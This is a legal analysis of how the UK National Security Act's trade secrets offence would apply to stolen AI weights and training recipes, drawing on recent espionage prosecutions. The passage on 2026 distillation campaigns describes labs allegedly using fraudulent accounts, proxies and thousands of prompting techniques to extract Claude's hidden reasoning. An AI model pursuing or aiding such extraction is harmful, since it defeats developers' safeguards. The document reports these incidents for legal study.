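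If Ruth gives the recipe to a United States government laboratory, the prosecution can therefore make the same argument as it would for any other foreign government's laboratory. It would not be a defence that the two countries share intelligence, and section 2 does not contain the defence in section 3 for activities that the UK has agreed to. If she joins a private American developer with a Pentagon contract, the prosecution has to connect the recipe to that contract, as with any other private company that receives government money. A public university in an American state raises the same questions as other state universities, because the state's own government is a foreign power.

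Ruth's best protection is probably the requirement for the Attorney General's consent. Hall writes that the government is likely to take a particular interest in these prosecutions for geopolitical reasons, but that the Attorney General must act independently of it. Ruth's lawyers would argue that a prosecution was not in the public interest and that the London laboratory could sue her instead. Correspondence between the two governments, which no jury would see, might then decide the case. A record that American officials had asked her for the recipe would strengthen the legal case against her, but could also make ministers more anxious to settle the matter privately.

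#### A purely private rival

If Ruth takes the recipe to a foreign company with no state owners, state funding or government contracts, she probably does not commit the offence.

A prosecutor might rely on the Home Office's view of awareness. Ruth knows that her new employer pays tax and that its government has made AI a national priority, so the prosecutor could argue that she is aware the government will gain from the company's success. But it is far from certain that one stolen recipe will increase the company's tax bill. If such a remote gain were enough, nearly every theft by a foreign competitor would meet the condition, and Parliament would have had no reason to require a link to a state.

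Only unusual evidence would change this result. It might show that an official secretly asked the company to recruit Ruth and that she knew this. Or it might show that she told a friend she was joining the company because she believed it would pass the recipe to the country's armed forces. If she wrote only that she wanted her country to win the AI race, that would be more ambiguous, because a country can win through its private companies.

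### Designated bodies under the 2026 Act

The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 added another way to prove the link. Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the Act to 8 July 2026 and says it responds to a perceived gap between sanctions, terrorism law and the National Security Act. The Home Secretary can now designate an organisation if they reasonably believe it is or has been involved in certain hostile activity linked to a foreign state, and consider designation necessary to protect the UK's safety or interests. This activity includes the trade secrets offence, so the Home Secretary could designate a company because it had stolen trade secrets for a foreign government.

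For the section 2 offence, a link to a designated body can replace the link to a foreign power. The new condition in section 33B closely follows the old one, but the Home Office mentions no equivalent, in its notes on the Bill, to the rule that prosecutors need not identify a particular foreign power. A prosecutor would therefore probably have to show which designated body the defendant meant to benefit.

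The defendant may not have to know that the body is designated. The Home Office expressly says that this knowledge is not required for the separate new offence of assisting a designated body. For section 2, it says only that a person who acts for the body must know, or ought reasonably to know, that they are doing so. An engineer who knows which company she works for would seem to meet this requirement even if she has never seen the list of designated bodies. The defence could argue that such a serious offence should require her to know that the company is designated.

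The government's notice *First groups designated as threat to national security* (2026) announced three designations on 17 July 2026, after Parliament had approved them:

- the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of the Iranian state
- the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right (IMCR)
- the GRU Volunteer Corps, which Russian military intelligence controls

None of the designated bodies is a technology company or a research institute. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises the official correspondence about the designations, describes the IMCR as a group that emerged in March 2026 and claimed seven attacks on places in the UK linked to Jewish and Israeli communities. It also lists cyber activity among the IRGC's operations, so the IRGC is the most likely of them to want a stolen model. But the IRGC is already part of a foreign government, so a person who stole weights for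 it would have met the original condition.

The 2026 Act would make more difference if ministers designated a technology company. Two hypothetical examples in the Home Office's notes suggest that it has this in mind. In one, a state-backed company helps a foreign power to spy on the UK. In the other, a state-owned enterprise looks for experimental British technology that could help its government's military expansion. After being designated for espionage, the enterprise pays an employee of a British military technology company £10,000 to help develop new equipment. The Home Office concludes that the employee may be guilty of accepting a benefit from a designated body, a separate offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

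If Ruth's state-owned employer were on the list, the prosecution would not have to prove that a ministry was directing it. It would be enough that she gave the company the recipe to benefit the company, and the argument about Parliament leaving out state-owned companies would no longer help her. The same would be true of a private company on the list, however small the government's stake in it.

Designation should not make Ruth's earlier disclosure criminal, because the company was not a designated body when she sent the email. But if she keeps her own copy for the company's benefit after the designation takes effect, she could commit the offence by retaining it. This rests on the same untested reasoning that applies to files copied before section 2 came into force.

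## Hacking, copying through queries, and weights held abroad

Many people who might steal AI material for a foreign state will never come to Britain. Section 2 can still apply to them, because it covers conduct "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". Under subsection (5), however, conduct wholly outside the UK is an offence only if a UK person possesses or controls the trade secret. Section 1 has no such limit, so a person abroad who takes protected information can commit that offence whoever holds the information.

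A UK person can be a company or association formed under UK law, anyone who lives in the UK, or a UK national living anywhere. UK nationals include British Nationals (Overseas), a status that many people from Hong Kong hold. A company's ownership makes no difference, so an American developer's subsidiary is a UK person if it was formed under English law. A company formed in Delaware is not a UK person, even if most of its researchers work in London.

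This limit concerns only who holds the secret. Under section 36, the thief can have any nationality, or be a company formed in any country, and prosecutors can bring the case anywhere in the UK. By contrast, when the conduct is wholly abroad, section 3, on helping a foreign intelligence service, covers only UK persons and people who work for the Crown.

No court has applied section 2(5) to AI material, so the conclusions below are inferences from its wording, except those taken from the Home Office's notes.

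### Weights that belong to a British company

Suppose an officer of a foreign intelligence service, working from his own capital, breaks into servers in Cambridge and copies a British developer's weights. Section 2 applies whether the law treats the hack as taking place in the UK or abroad, because the developer is a UK person and holds the weights. The Home Office's *Explanatory Notes* (2023) give unauthorised access to a computer system as an example of unauthorised conduct. In their example of the stolen clean-energy plans, the recipient also opens the files from overseas. The officer's job establishes the link to a foreign power, so the prosecution's main difficulties would be identifying him and getting him to court.

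If he then passes the file to a nearby state laboratory, that is a separate disclosure made wholly abroad. It is still an offence because the developer still has its weights. A stolen prototype chip could be different because the developer would no longer have the chip, though it would normally still have the secret design.

The result is the same if the British company keeps its weights in a data centre in Virginia and a technician there copies them for a foreign ministry. Section 2(5) does not depend on where the secret is. The company can move or delete the file and decides who can open it, so it controls the weights even if an American cloud provider possesses the disks. American prosecutors would probably want the case too, and the technician, the data centre and most of the witnesses would be in the United States.

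It is less certain that section 2 covers the theft of a licensed copy. If the British company lets an American partner run the weights on the partner's own machines, and someone steals them from there, the defence could argue that the trade secret is the particular file taken, which no UK person controlled. The prosecution would reply that the secret is the information, which the British company also has in Cambridge. The prosecution's reading is probably right, because people normally speak of one secret however many copies exist. But on that reading, section 2 could also cover the theft of an American model's weights in California if a British company held a full copy.

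### American weights reached through a London office

If an employee in London copies her American employer's weights for a foreign state, subsection (5) does not apply, because at least part of her conduct, typing the commands, takes place in the UK. It would make no difference that the employer is American or that the file moved from one American server to another.

Section 2 is harder to apply to a hacker abroad who steals her password and uses it to log in directly to the server in America. The prosecution would then probably have to show that a UK person possessed or controlled the weights.

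The Act does not define "control". In ordinary use it means the power to decide what happens to something. An administrator in London who can delete the weights, move them or let others open them has that power. An engineer who can only send requests to the model does not. It is unclear whether an engineer has control if they can open and copy the weights but cannot change the original or decide who else sees it.

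Being able to log in and open the weights probably does not amount to control. Section 2(9) defines "retains" in much the same words, so if a login amounted to control, an employee would be retaining every file her login could open. The prosecution has a better argument once she downloads the weights to a laptop in London, because she then possesses a copy.

The defence could still say that she holds the copy for her American employer and has no control of her own. The prosecution would reply that a UK person includes any individual who lives in the UK, and that section 2 does not require ownership or exclusive control. But UK nationals also count wherever they live, so that argument could oddly bring all the weights managed by one British administrator in San Francisco within section 2, and a thief in Texas who did not know about her could commit a British offence by stealing them.

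Parliament probably did not intend that, and a court might avoid it by discounting control that an employee exercises only for an employer. A prosecutor would do better to rely on a London subsidiary, if there is one. If the subsidiary runs the servers or decides who gets access under an agreement with its parent, it is a UK person with control in its own right. If it only employs researchers who use the parent's systems, it may have no more control than they do.

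### Where a remote intrusion takes place

The location of a hack matters when no UK person holds the weights. Suppose a Delaware company rents machines near London from another American company, and a hacker abroad copies weights from them. (If a British company ran the machines, a prosecutor could argue that it had the weights in its possession.)

The prosecution would argue that the hack did not take place wholly abroad, because copying is one of the acts that section 2 prohibits and the machine that made the copy was in England. The defence would answer that the Act refers to a person's conduct, and that the hacker only typed at a keyboard in another country. On this view, the copying in England was a result of his conduct and not part of it.

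The Home Office's *Explanatory Notes* give the defence some support. They justify applying section 1 outside the UK by citing people who "use cyber means to access protected information remotely". They also explain that, without jurisdiction over conduct abroad, the law would not catch someone who flies a drone over a prohibited place from outside British waters, even though the drone is in the UK. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 avoids this problem by treating a target computer in the UK as a sufficient link, but section 2 contains no such rule.

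The prosecution's best argument rests on the word "wholly", which means that even a small part of the conduct in the UK is enough. A court would probably accept that someone who makes an English server copy a file is acting partly in England, but this is untested. The same argument could help in the London office case if the hacker took over an employee's laptop and ran the theft through it, but a laptop that only passed on his commands would be a weaker link to the UK than the server holding the weights.

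### American weights with no British link

An employee of a Californian developer might copy its model weights in California for a foreign ministry. If no UK person has or controls a copy, and none of the conduct takes place in the UK, section 2 does not apply. Section 1 could apply only if the weights were protected information and the purpose was prejudicial to the UK, which would rarely be true of an ordinary commercial model.

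The result would change if she brought the weights to Britain, even if she was only changing planes at Heathrow with the drive in her bag. She would then be retaining the secret in the UK for a foreign power, and it would no longer matter that its owner was American.

The answer might also change if she were British. Once she has made her copy, a UK national possesses the trade secret, read literally, and subsection (5) does not exclude the thief. On that reading, section 2 would cover whatever a British citizen did with a stolen secret anywhere in the world. The better view is probably narrower, because Parliament expressly made jurisdiction depend on whether the offender is a UK person in section 3 and could have used the same words in section 2.

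### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

A foreign company may not need to steal a model's weights if it can learn enough from the model's answers. In distillation, developers send many questions to a strong "teacher" model and train a weaker "student" model to imitate its answers, without needing access to the teacher's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that laboratories often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model.

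In that paper, published in February 2026, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. In the same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic then told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

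The figures in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are larger again. It accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
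| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals are a poor guide to how intensively each company used Claude. Alibaba's total also overlaps with the one Anthropic gave the senators, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Of the other two companies, SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax allegedly resold access to American models through a shell company to collect the answers.

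These are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI names five of the same seven companies, which supports the general claim but not the exact numbers. China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common practice that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

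### Whether distillation takes a trade secret

Section 2 probably does not apply to these campaigns, because the models belonged to American companies and the published accounts identify no conduct in Britain and no UK person who controlled the models. A more useful case to consider is a foreign laboratory distilling a British developer's model in the same way.

#### Ordinary answers and hidden reasoning

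A model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret because the developer sells them to the public. Even the answer to a new question is "available" to other experts, since they could have asked the same question and received much the same answer. A prosecutor could still argue that nobody in the field knew the answer, because it did not exist until someone asked. A ban on customers in one country would not make the answers less available, since the test concerns experts in the field generally.

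Collecting millions of answers probably does not make them the developer's trade secret either. The collection may be valuable and unavailable to others, but the foreign laboratory chose the questions and compiled the answers.

Hidden reasoning is a stronger basis for a charge because experts in the field cannot normally get it and the developer tries to protect it. Some models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and the developer withholds the full text from users, partly to prevent distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all obtained such text from Claude.

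The defence would argue that text is available if a customer can obtain it by asking in the right way. But Anthropic reports that an unnamed laboratory sent over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude disclose its reasoning, and that most failed. Material that takes that much effort and deception to extract is not available in any ordinary sense. The prosecution would still have to prove that the material has value. One page of a model's working on a routine coding problem is worth almost nothing, so the charge would have to cover a large body of such text and rely on its usefulness for training.

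#### Breaking the terms of service

A breach of contract does not automatically make copying unauthorised. If a customer opens an account honestly, the developer consents to the customer receiving and saving answers. The terms may forbid training a competing model on those answers, but that restricts use, which section 2 does not cover.

The alleged campaigns differ because the developer never knowingly dealt with these customers. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used proxy services with networks of fraudulent accounts. Some of those services also used stolen login credentials, and nobody with the power to consent had agreed to that access. Accounts opened under false names are a slightly less clear case, because the developer did agree to open them, but only because someone had deceived it about the customer's identity. A court would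 probably find no real consent. The disguise would also help to prove that the laboratory knew it had no permission.

#### The capability itself

A prosecutor might try to avoid the problem that the model's answers are public by arguing that the secret is the model's capability, such as its skill at programming. The developer spent heavily to create that skill, and the student model now has some of it.

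This argument is unlikely to succeed. Although "information" in the Act includes techniques and procedures, the ability to do something is different from information about how to do it. Anyone who uses the model can see that it programs well, but not the weights or the training method that produce this skill, and distillation does not give the foreign laboratory either of them. The student model has different weights, and possibly a different design, so it is not a copy in the way that a compressed file is. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's ruling in *Getty* that a model trained on photographs was not a copy of them supports the same conclusion, though she was applying copyright law.

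Customers' own secrets may be a better subject for a charge. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their users' conversations into Claude and trained on the results, and that some of those conversations contained confidential company data. If one contained a British manufacturer's secret design, a UK person would hold the secret and section 2(5) would be satisfied. The prosecution would have to check whether the manufacturer had agreed to terms that allowed some reuse of its data before it could say the copying was unauthorised.

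Taking a model's hidden reasoning comes closer to the trade secrets offence than taking anything else a laboratory can get by querying the model. A charge would still need a link to a foreign power. American agencies say China's government is aware of copying through queries, but that awareness does not establish the link.

### Charging people who stay abroad

Britain has no extradition treaty with China, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, British prosecutors charged two Russian men but did not ask Russia to hand them over, because they knew it would refuse.

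Suspects are easier to arrest when they travel. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain American aviation secrets, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source. Belgian police arrested him, and Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. Britain could make a similar request to a country with which it has an extradition arrangement. That country would normally check whether the conduct is also a crime under its own law, which is likely for stolen weights but doubtful for distillation. It might also refuse to extradite someone for a political offence, a category that can include spying. A trade secrets charge may carry less risk of refusal on that ground than a section 1 charge, because it looks more like ordinary theft.

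A government hacker might also claim immunity. The State Immunity Act 1978 leaves criminal cases largely to international law, under which serving heads of state and foreign ministers have complete immunity while in office, and accredited diplomats have immunity in the country where they are posted. Other officials can claim immunity only for official acts, and even then it has limits. In 2011 the High Court rejected an immunity claim by Bat Khurts, a Mongolian security official whom Germany wanted to prosecute for an abduction that took place partly in Germany. The court held that he could be prosecuted for such a crime in the country where he had committed it, even though he had acted for his government.

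That reasoning would help against an officer who came to London to bribe an engineer. It is less certain to help against one who hacked a British server from his own country, because he could argue that he had committed no crime on British soil. Section 31(7), which applies the foreign power condition to a foreign power's own staff, does not mention immunity.

Prosecutors can charge a foreign company too, and the penalty would be a fine. The fine would be hard to collect if the company has no money or property in Britain. A company with British customers or a London office has more to lose.

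A charge can be useful even if the defendant never comes to court. An arrest warrant makes it risky for a hacker to travel to a country that might extradite him. The charge also publicly names the hacker and the government that prosecutors believe was behind the theft, which may discourage companies from hiring him or doing business with his employer.

Governments can get some of these effects without a criminal case. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes an American bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for distillation attacks and would allow, but not require, the president to sanction them. According to the article, this discretion gives the government leverage because it can withhold sanctions if the companies stop. British prosecutors have less room to bargain this way because they are supposed to decide cases on the evidence and the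 public interest.

Just Security notes that sanctions can also rest on classified material that stays secret. Under section 38, a court can exclude the public from parts of a trial to protect national security, but the prosecution must still prove its case with evidence that the defence can challenge. If the only proof of who took the weights comes from an intelligence source inside a foreign government, ministers may prefer sanctions to a trial that could expose the source.

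## What UK prosecutions show about proof

Nobody appears to have been charged with the trade secrets offence by early December 2026, based on a search of announcements by prosecutors, police, ministers and the Act's independent reviewer. Evidence of how prosecutors prove cases under the Act therefore comes from other offences, mainly assisting a foreign intelligence service (section 3).

The search could have missed a charge, because the government doesn't publish full figures. Hall noted in his review that state threats law has nothing like the detailed quarterly statistics on terrorism powers, and that people had told him they were nervous about showing hostile states how the police use the new powers. He recommended that the Home Secretary set a date for publishing figures. In its July 2026 impact assessment for the State Threats Act, the Home Office promised to record charges and convictions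 twice a year, but only for the new offences involving designated bodies. Hall had planned to discuss prosecutions in a second annual report. When his term ended in November 2026, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website* still mentioned only the first report.

### The record of charges

In the latest official total found, from December 2025, the Home Office counted ten people charged under the Act and four convicted. Later announcements bring those totals to at least fourteen charged and six convicted.

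The first charges under the Act came in April 2024, after an arson attack on a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. UK Defence Journal's *Several charged under new National Security Act* lists preparatory conduct among the charges against Dylan Earl, one of the organisers. According to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, three of the men he helped to recruit were convicted of aggravated arson, an ordinary crime rather than an offence under the Act.

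Howard Phillips, from Essex, offered his services to undercover British officers he thought were Russian agents. The Metropolitan Police's *Man who attempted to be Russian spy convicted* describes how he gave them a USB drive with a document advertising his ability to travel unnoticed. A jury convicted him under section 3 in July 2025. UK Defence Journal's *Essex man jailed for offering to spy for Russia* (2025) reports a sentence of seven years. The CPS said after the verdict that neither motive nor success matters to this offence.

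Several cases had produced no reported verdict by early December 2026. In May 2025 prosecutors charged three Iranian men under section 3 and also charged one of them with preparing serious violence, according to Brian Sims in *Security Matters*. The CPS's *Two men charged with National Security Act offence* (2026) names two more men accused of gathering information and scouting targets for Iran. In September, the Metropolitan Police's *Man charged with National Security Act offences* (2026) announced charges against Joshua Cammidge over alleged contact with the GRU Volunteer Corps. Ministers had designated that group in July, but prosecutors used the original offences in sections 3 and 18.

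The case closest to a theft of research began in October 2026. ABC News' *Royal Navy member to appear in court on spying charges* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Teddy Young of obtaining, copying, recording or retaining protected information for a foreign power, and of preparing to disclose such information. The police have not named the foreign power. Section 2 uses the same verbs and requires the same link to a foreign state, so a trial could produce the first judicial interpretation of words that would matter in an AI case. That may take a while, as more than sixteen months passed between Young's first arrest and the charges.

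These are minimum figures, compiled from the announcements, and some people appear in more than one row:

| Offence | People charged | People convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: protected information | 1 | None found |
| Section 2: trade secrets | None found | None found |
| Section 3: assisting a foreign intelligence service | 11 | 3 |
| Section 5: unauthorised access to a prohibited place | 1 | 1 |
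| Section 13: foreign interference | 3 | None found |
| Section 17: benefits from a foreign intelligence service | 1 | 1 |
| Section 18: preparatory conduct | 4 | 1 |

Prosecutors were also still winning convictions under older law. In Parallel Parliament's *Espionage* (2025), a minister said that eight people had been convicted of espionage offences in the year to September 2025, under section 3, the Official Secrets Act 1911 and the law of conspiracy.

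### The case against Yuen and Wai

On 7 May 2026, after a nine-week trial, an Old Bailey jury convicted Bill Yuen and Peter Wai of assisting a foreign intelligence service. These were the first convictions under the Act related to China. Parallel Parliament's *National Security Debate* (2026) records the security minister telling MPs that the service was the Hong Kong police. Yuen, a retired Hong Kong police superintendent, was the office manager of the Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office in London, which represents Hong Kong's government. Wai was a Border Force officer and volunteer police constable who also ran a security company.

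JURIST's *UK court imprisons two men for spying on Hong Kong dissidents* (2026) reports that the jury convicted the men by ten to two, the smallest majority that an English court accepts from twelve jurors. The jury could not agree on a separate charge of foreign interference over a break-in at a woman's flat.

#### The charge

In May 2024, prosecutors charged Yuen, Wai and Wai's friend Matthew Trickett, an immigration enforcement officer, under section 3(1), which requires an intention to help a foreign intelligence service (Counter Terrorism Policing, *Three people charged with offences under the National Security Act*). Trickett died soon afterwards. The jury instead convicted Yuen and Wai under section 3(2), which also covers people who didn't know their conduct was likely to help but should have.

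In her Central Criminal Court sentencing remarks, *Rex -v- Chung Biu (Bill) Yuen & Chi Leung (Peter) Wai*, Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb was sure that both men actually knew, and she rejected the argument that an offence under section 3(2) is less blameworthy than one under section 3(1).

#### Tasking

The prosecution reconstructed a chain of requests from the defendants' phones. People in Hong Kong, several of them retired police officers, sent requests to Yuen. He passed them to Wai, who did the work or gave it to Trickett and others. The judge described four episodes between January and April 2024:

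- Wai looked up immigration information and sent it to Yuen, who replied that he only wanted to know.
- Yuen sent Wai identity documents, a photograph and a police report about Monica Kwong, whose former employer in Hong Kong had accused her of fraud. Wai found her address in a Home Office database, and people he had commissioned filmed her and her young son at their door.
- A retired officer asked about a pro-democracy activist, whom the court called N. Wai and Trickett discussed the request, and Yuen reported back that finding her details would take more time and resources.
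- The same officer asked about two designers in a business dispute. Yuen and Wai spoke for nine minutes, and Wai then contacted Trickett about possible work in Germany.

The search for Kwong ended in Pontefract, Yorkshire, where Wai had travelled with Kwong's former employer and two retired Hong Kong officers. Kwong had already left, and the security services had put covert equipment in her flat. Police arrested nine people there.

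The third and fourth episodes produced little or nothing but still counted under section 3, which covers "conduct of any kind". Section 2 is narrower. A researcher who agrees to look for a training recipe but never finds it has not obtained a trade secret, so prosecutors would need to charge her with something else, such as preparatory conduct.

#### Payment and knowledge

The two sides agreed that Wai had received £5,500 from Yuen, and HK$590,000 (over £50,000) in cash in his Hong Kong bank account. He transferred HK$120,000 to Yuen. The judge attributed the offending mainly to loyalty to the Chinese state rather than to money.

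Wai said he had been doing legitimate private security work, and Yuen denied involvement. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Two men jailed for Hong Kong spying offences* says messages on Trickett's phone undermined both accounts, because they mentioned Yuen's payments and showed that Wai and Trickett understood the links to the Hong Kong authorities. Investigators had to search more than 20 terabytes of data in several languages.

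The judge also inferred knowledge from the men's experience. Yuen had been a police officer for 37 years and was in contact with a British officer responsible for protecting diplomats, but never mentioned Wai to him. Yuen may have thought Wai was a senior policeman, because Wai had carried a forged superintendent's warrant card, but the judge was still sure that Yuen knew the work was unauthorised.

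Wai's evidence on a further charge, misconduct in public office, is probably the most relevant to a laboratory. He had searched the Home Office database without a proper reason, and told the jury that he had not bothered to finish the training on its use because he was not paid for all of it. He had also ignored the warnings that appeared when he logged on. A researcher who skipped her laboratory's security training could expect a prosecutor to cite this as evidence that she ought to have known her copying was unauthorised. Wai's conviction for misconduct suggests how a jury might react to such an excuse, though it does not settle when someone ought to have known this under section 2.

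#### The sentences

In June 2026 the judge sentenced Yuen to eight years, and Wai to six years for assisting the service and a further four for misconduct. The section 3 offence has a maximum sentence of 14 years and had no sentencing guideline. The judge treated deterrence as central and said that people who serve a foreign power must expect severe punishment even without proof of actual damage. She assessed both men's culpability as high, and the harm as real and significant but below the highest level.

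The judge also sentenced the defendants on the section 3 charge only for what they did after the offence came into force on 20 December 2023. She did not have to consider a situation like that of a researcher who copies a file before that date and keeps it afterwards.

### Which evidence would carry over to a researcher

Messages would be at least as important in an AI case. A request for a named file, followed by a download and a reply, would prove tasking much as Yuen's exchanges with Wai did. Without a request, messages might be the only evidence that the researcher intended to benefit a foreign government. Messages on someone else's device may be the most useful, as Trickett's were, because a suspect can delete only their own copies.

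Payments are harder to interpret. A Border Force officer has no ordinary reason to receive cash for finding a woman's address, but an AI researcher who changes jobs may well receive a large salary and a signing bonus. Even Yuen's wages from the trade office proved little by themselves. Prosecutors would want evidence of a payment outside the employment contract, or of one made soon after a file was handed over.

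Travel is also weak evidence on its own. Yuen and Wai had met members of the retired officers' network in Hong Kong, and both went to the airport in the early hours to meet the group bound for Pontefract. But researchers often fly to conferences and interviews. A flight becomes useful evidence when it fits with other evidence, such as proof that the researcher met a ministry official on a trip she had told her employer was a holiday.

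Job offers would probably be central in an AI case, though the Hong Kong case had no real equivalent. An offer can be evidence of motive and timing, and a recruiter's questions may show what the new employer wanted. But most offers are innocent, and a foreign institute has good reason to hire an experienced engineer for her skill alone.

A prosecution for stealing a recipe would lack some of the strongest kinds of evidence used against Wai. He searched for people he had no professional reason to look up, while a researcher who takes a recipe normally has permission to open it. Kwong could tell the jury how she had lived in fear, but the victim of a copied recipe is a company that still has its own copy.

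Police could try the method they used against Phillips. If undercover officers posed as foreign buyers and a researcher sent them her laboratory's real recipe, she could meet the foreign power condition by intending to benefit a state, even though no state was involved. If the laboratory had helped police by substituting a worthless decoy, she would not have disclosed a trade secret, and prosecutors would have to consider an attempt or preparatory conduct. No court has dealt with such a case under section 2.

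### The collapse of the case against Cash and Berry

In April 2024, prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, an academic, with spying for China. They used the Official Secrets Act 1911 because the alleged conduct took place before the 2023 Act came into force. Both men denied the charges, and the Crown Prosecution Service dropped the case in September 2025, before trial.

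Under the 1911 Act, the information had to be useful to an "enemy". The Court of Appeal had ruled in *Roussev*, a case about spying for Russia, that a country could be an enemy if it threatened national security at the time. The CPS concluded that it needed evidence that China had been an "active threat". In three statements, its main witness, the deputy national security adviser Matthew Collins, described a range of Chinese threats but would not call China an "active threat". He understood his role as giving evidence in line with government policy at the time, while the CPS wanted evidence of fact.

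*Espionage cases and the Official Secrets Acts* gives the December 2025 findings of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy and the February 2026 replies. The committee found no improper influence and no deliberate attempt to obstruct the case, but it did find "misaligned expectations" and said that parts of the process looked shambolic from outside. It thought Collins's statements, taken together, plainly described an active threat, and it was surprised that the CPS considered the evidence too weak to put before a jury. The CPS stood by its decision, saying that there was no longer a realistic prospect of conviction and that there was a significant risk a judge would stop the trial for lack of evidence.

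#### What the 2023 Act removes and leaves

The 2023 Act does not use the word "enemy". In a trade secrets case, China's government is a foreign power whether ministers call it a threat, a competitor or a partner, so a witness like Collins would not have to say which it is. The Attorney General has said he has "no doubt" that the Cash and Berry case would have gone to trial if the Act had applied.

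The committee warned the government not to treat the collapse as a problem only with the old legislation. For example, in a section 3 case, calling someone a member of a foreign intelligence service could be diplomatically awkward. Section 1 has a similar weakness, because what counts as prejudicial to the UK depends partly on ministers' policy. If Britain had just agreed to share AI safety research with a country, an official might struggle to explain why passing a finding to that country was prejudicial.

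A smaller problem under section 2 is proving the recipient's link to a foreign state. If the recipient is a ministry, its own website may be enough. If it is a company that allegedly acts for a ministry, prosecutors have to explain that relationship to the jury, and the best evidence may come from intelligence. The Home Office acknowledges in its impact assessment that a link between a proxy and a foreign intelligence service can be hard to prove in court, and that proving it risks disclosing sensitive material. An academic expert could sometimes explain the relationship instead. The jury in Yuen and Wai's case heard expert evidence on how the Chinese authorities pursue people abroad.

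The government replied that the 2023 Act had "mostly resolved" the difficulty with the enemy test, but accepted that other risks remain. It promised guidance on the role of government witnesses, the disclosure of draft statements, and whether to rely on a single witness. The committee had also asked for a formal meeting of everyone involved within 30 days of charge. The CPS agreed to early meetings but wanted to decide their timing case by case.

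### Proving a secret in a public courtroom

In a section 2 trial, the prosecution would have to convince a jury that a training method was secret and valuable while trying not to reveal it to reporters and rivals in the public seats. Section 38 lets the judge exclude the public only where this is "necessary in the interests of national security", and never when passing sentence. A judge might exclude the public to protect the weights of a model that can find flaws in widely used encryption, but probably not to protect a cheaper method of training a shopping assistant, however much its owner would lose from disclosure.

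For a purely commercial secret, the prosecution would have to rely on the courts' general power to sit in private where publicity would defeat the purpose of the proceedings. In *Scott v Scott* (1913), the House of Lords gave litigation over a secret process as an example. That remark concerned civil cases, and a criminal court may be less willing to sit in private when the defendant could go to prison. The 2018 civil regulations allow a court to restrict access to documents and hearings to protect a trade secret, but the 2023 Act has no equivalent rule for section 2.

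Hall thinks courts should be very careful about using section 38 to close a trial, because public trials expose what foreign states have done and secret ones give those states something to criticise. A judge could often let jurors read a document without having it read aloud, or have witnesses use a label such as "setting A", just as an activist was called N in the Hong Kong trial.

This works less well when the defence disputes that the recipe was secret. Its expert would want to compare each step of the recipe with published papers, and the public could learn a good deal from the resulting argument. The people best qualified to advise the defendant's lawyers may also work for the laboratory's competitors, and they would remember the material even if the court restricted what they could do with it.

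A case about stolen weights would be easier to prove than one about a stolen recipe. An investigator can show that two files are identical by comparing short digital fingerprints, without revealing the weights themselves, and access records can show that the file never left the developer's systems before the theft. The company might still have to reveal training costs or sales forecasts to show that the weights were valuable. If a defendant took both, prosecutors should probably base the charge on the weights and use the recipe only as background.

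### The Attorney General and the choice of charge

A prosecution under section 2 needs the Attorney General's consent, so the CPS must first make a detailed written case. Hall considers this an effective way to make prosecutors consider whether the evidence is strong enough and whether a trial is in the public interest. He has found that they generally exercise similar discretion well in terrorism cases, but says this offers limited reassurance to people who want to know whether their conduct is lawful.

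Ministers and officials can tell the Attorney General about likely consequences abroad, including retaliation against British officials, but they do not make the decision. The committee was satisfied that the Attorney General had acted properly in the Cash and Berry case, and regretted only that nobody had told him more about the evidential problems earlier.

Hall points out that if consent is refused, prosecutors may still have an ordinary offence available. In an AI case, that might be fraud or unauthorised access to a computer. Sections 19 to 22 of the Act then allow a heavier sentence if the judge finds that the foreign power condition is met. This could suit a laboratory's case, since the jury would not have to decide whether a recipe was a trade secret. But the sentence could not exceed the maximum for the ordinary offence, which may be well below 14 years.

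### Whether the laboratory goes to the police

Section 2 does not require a laboratory to report a theft, and a laboratory has several reasons not to. Customers and investors would learn from a public case that its security had failed. Its engineers would have to spend weeks explaining their work to detectives, and the defence would look for evidence of shared passwords and careless copying. The laboratory also could not settle the case privately, as it could a civil claim.

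Prosecution is also slow. Yuen and Wai waited two years from arrest to verdict. But the police can seize phones and ask for bank records, which are the most likely places to find a link to a foreign state. The laboratory on its own may see only that an employee downloaded some files and resigned.

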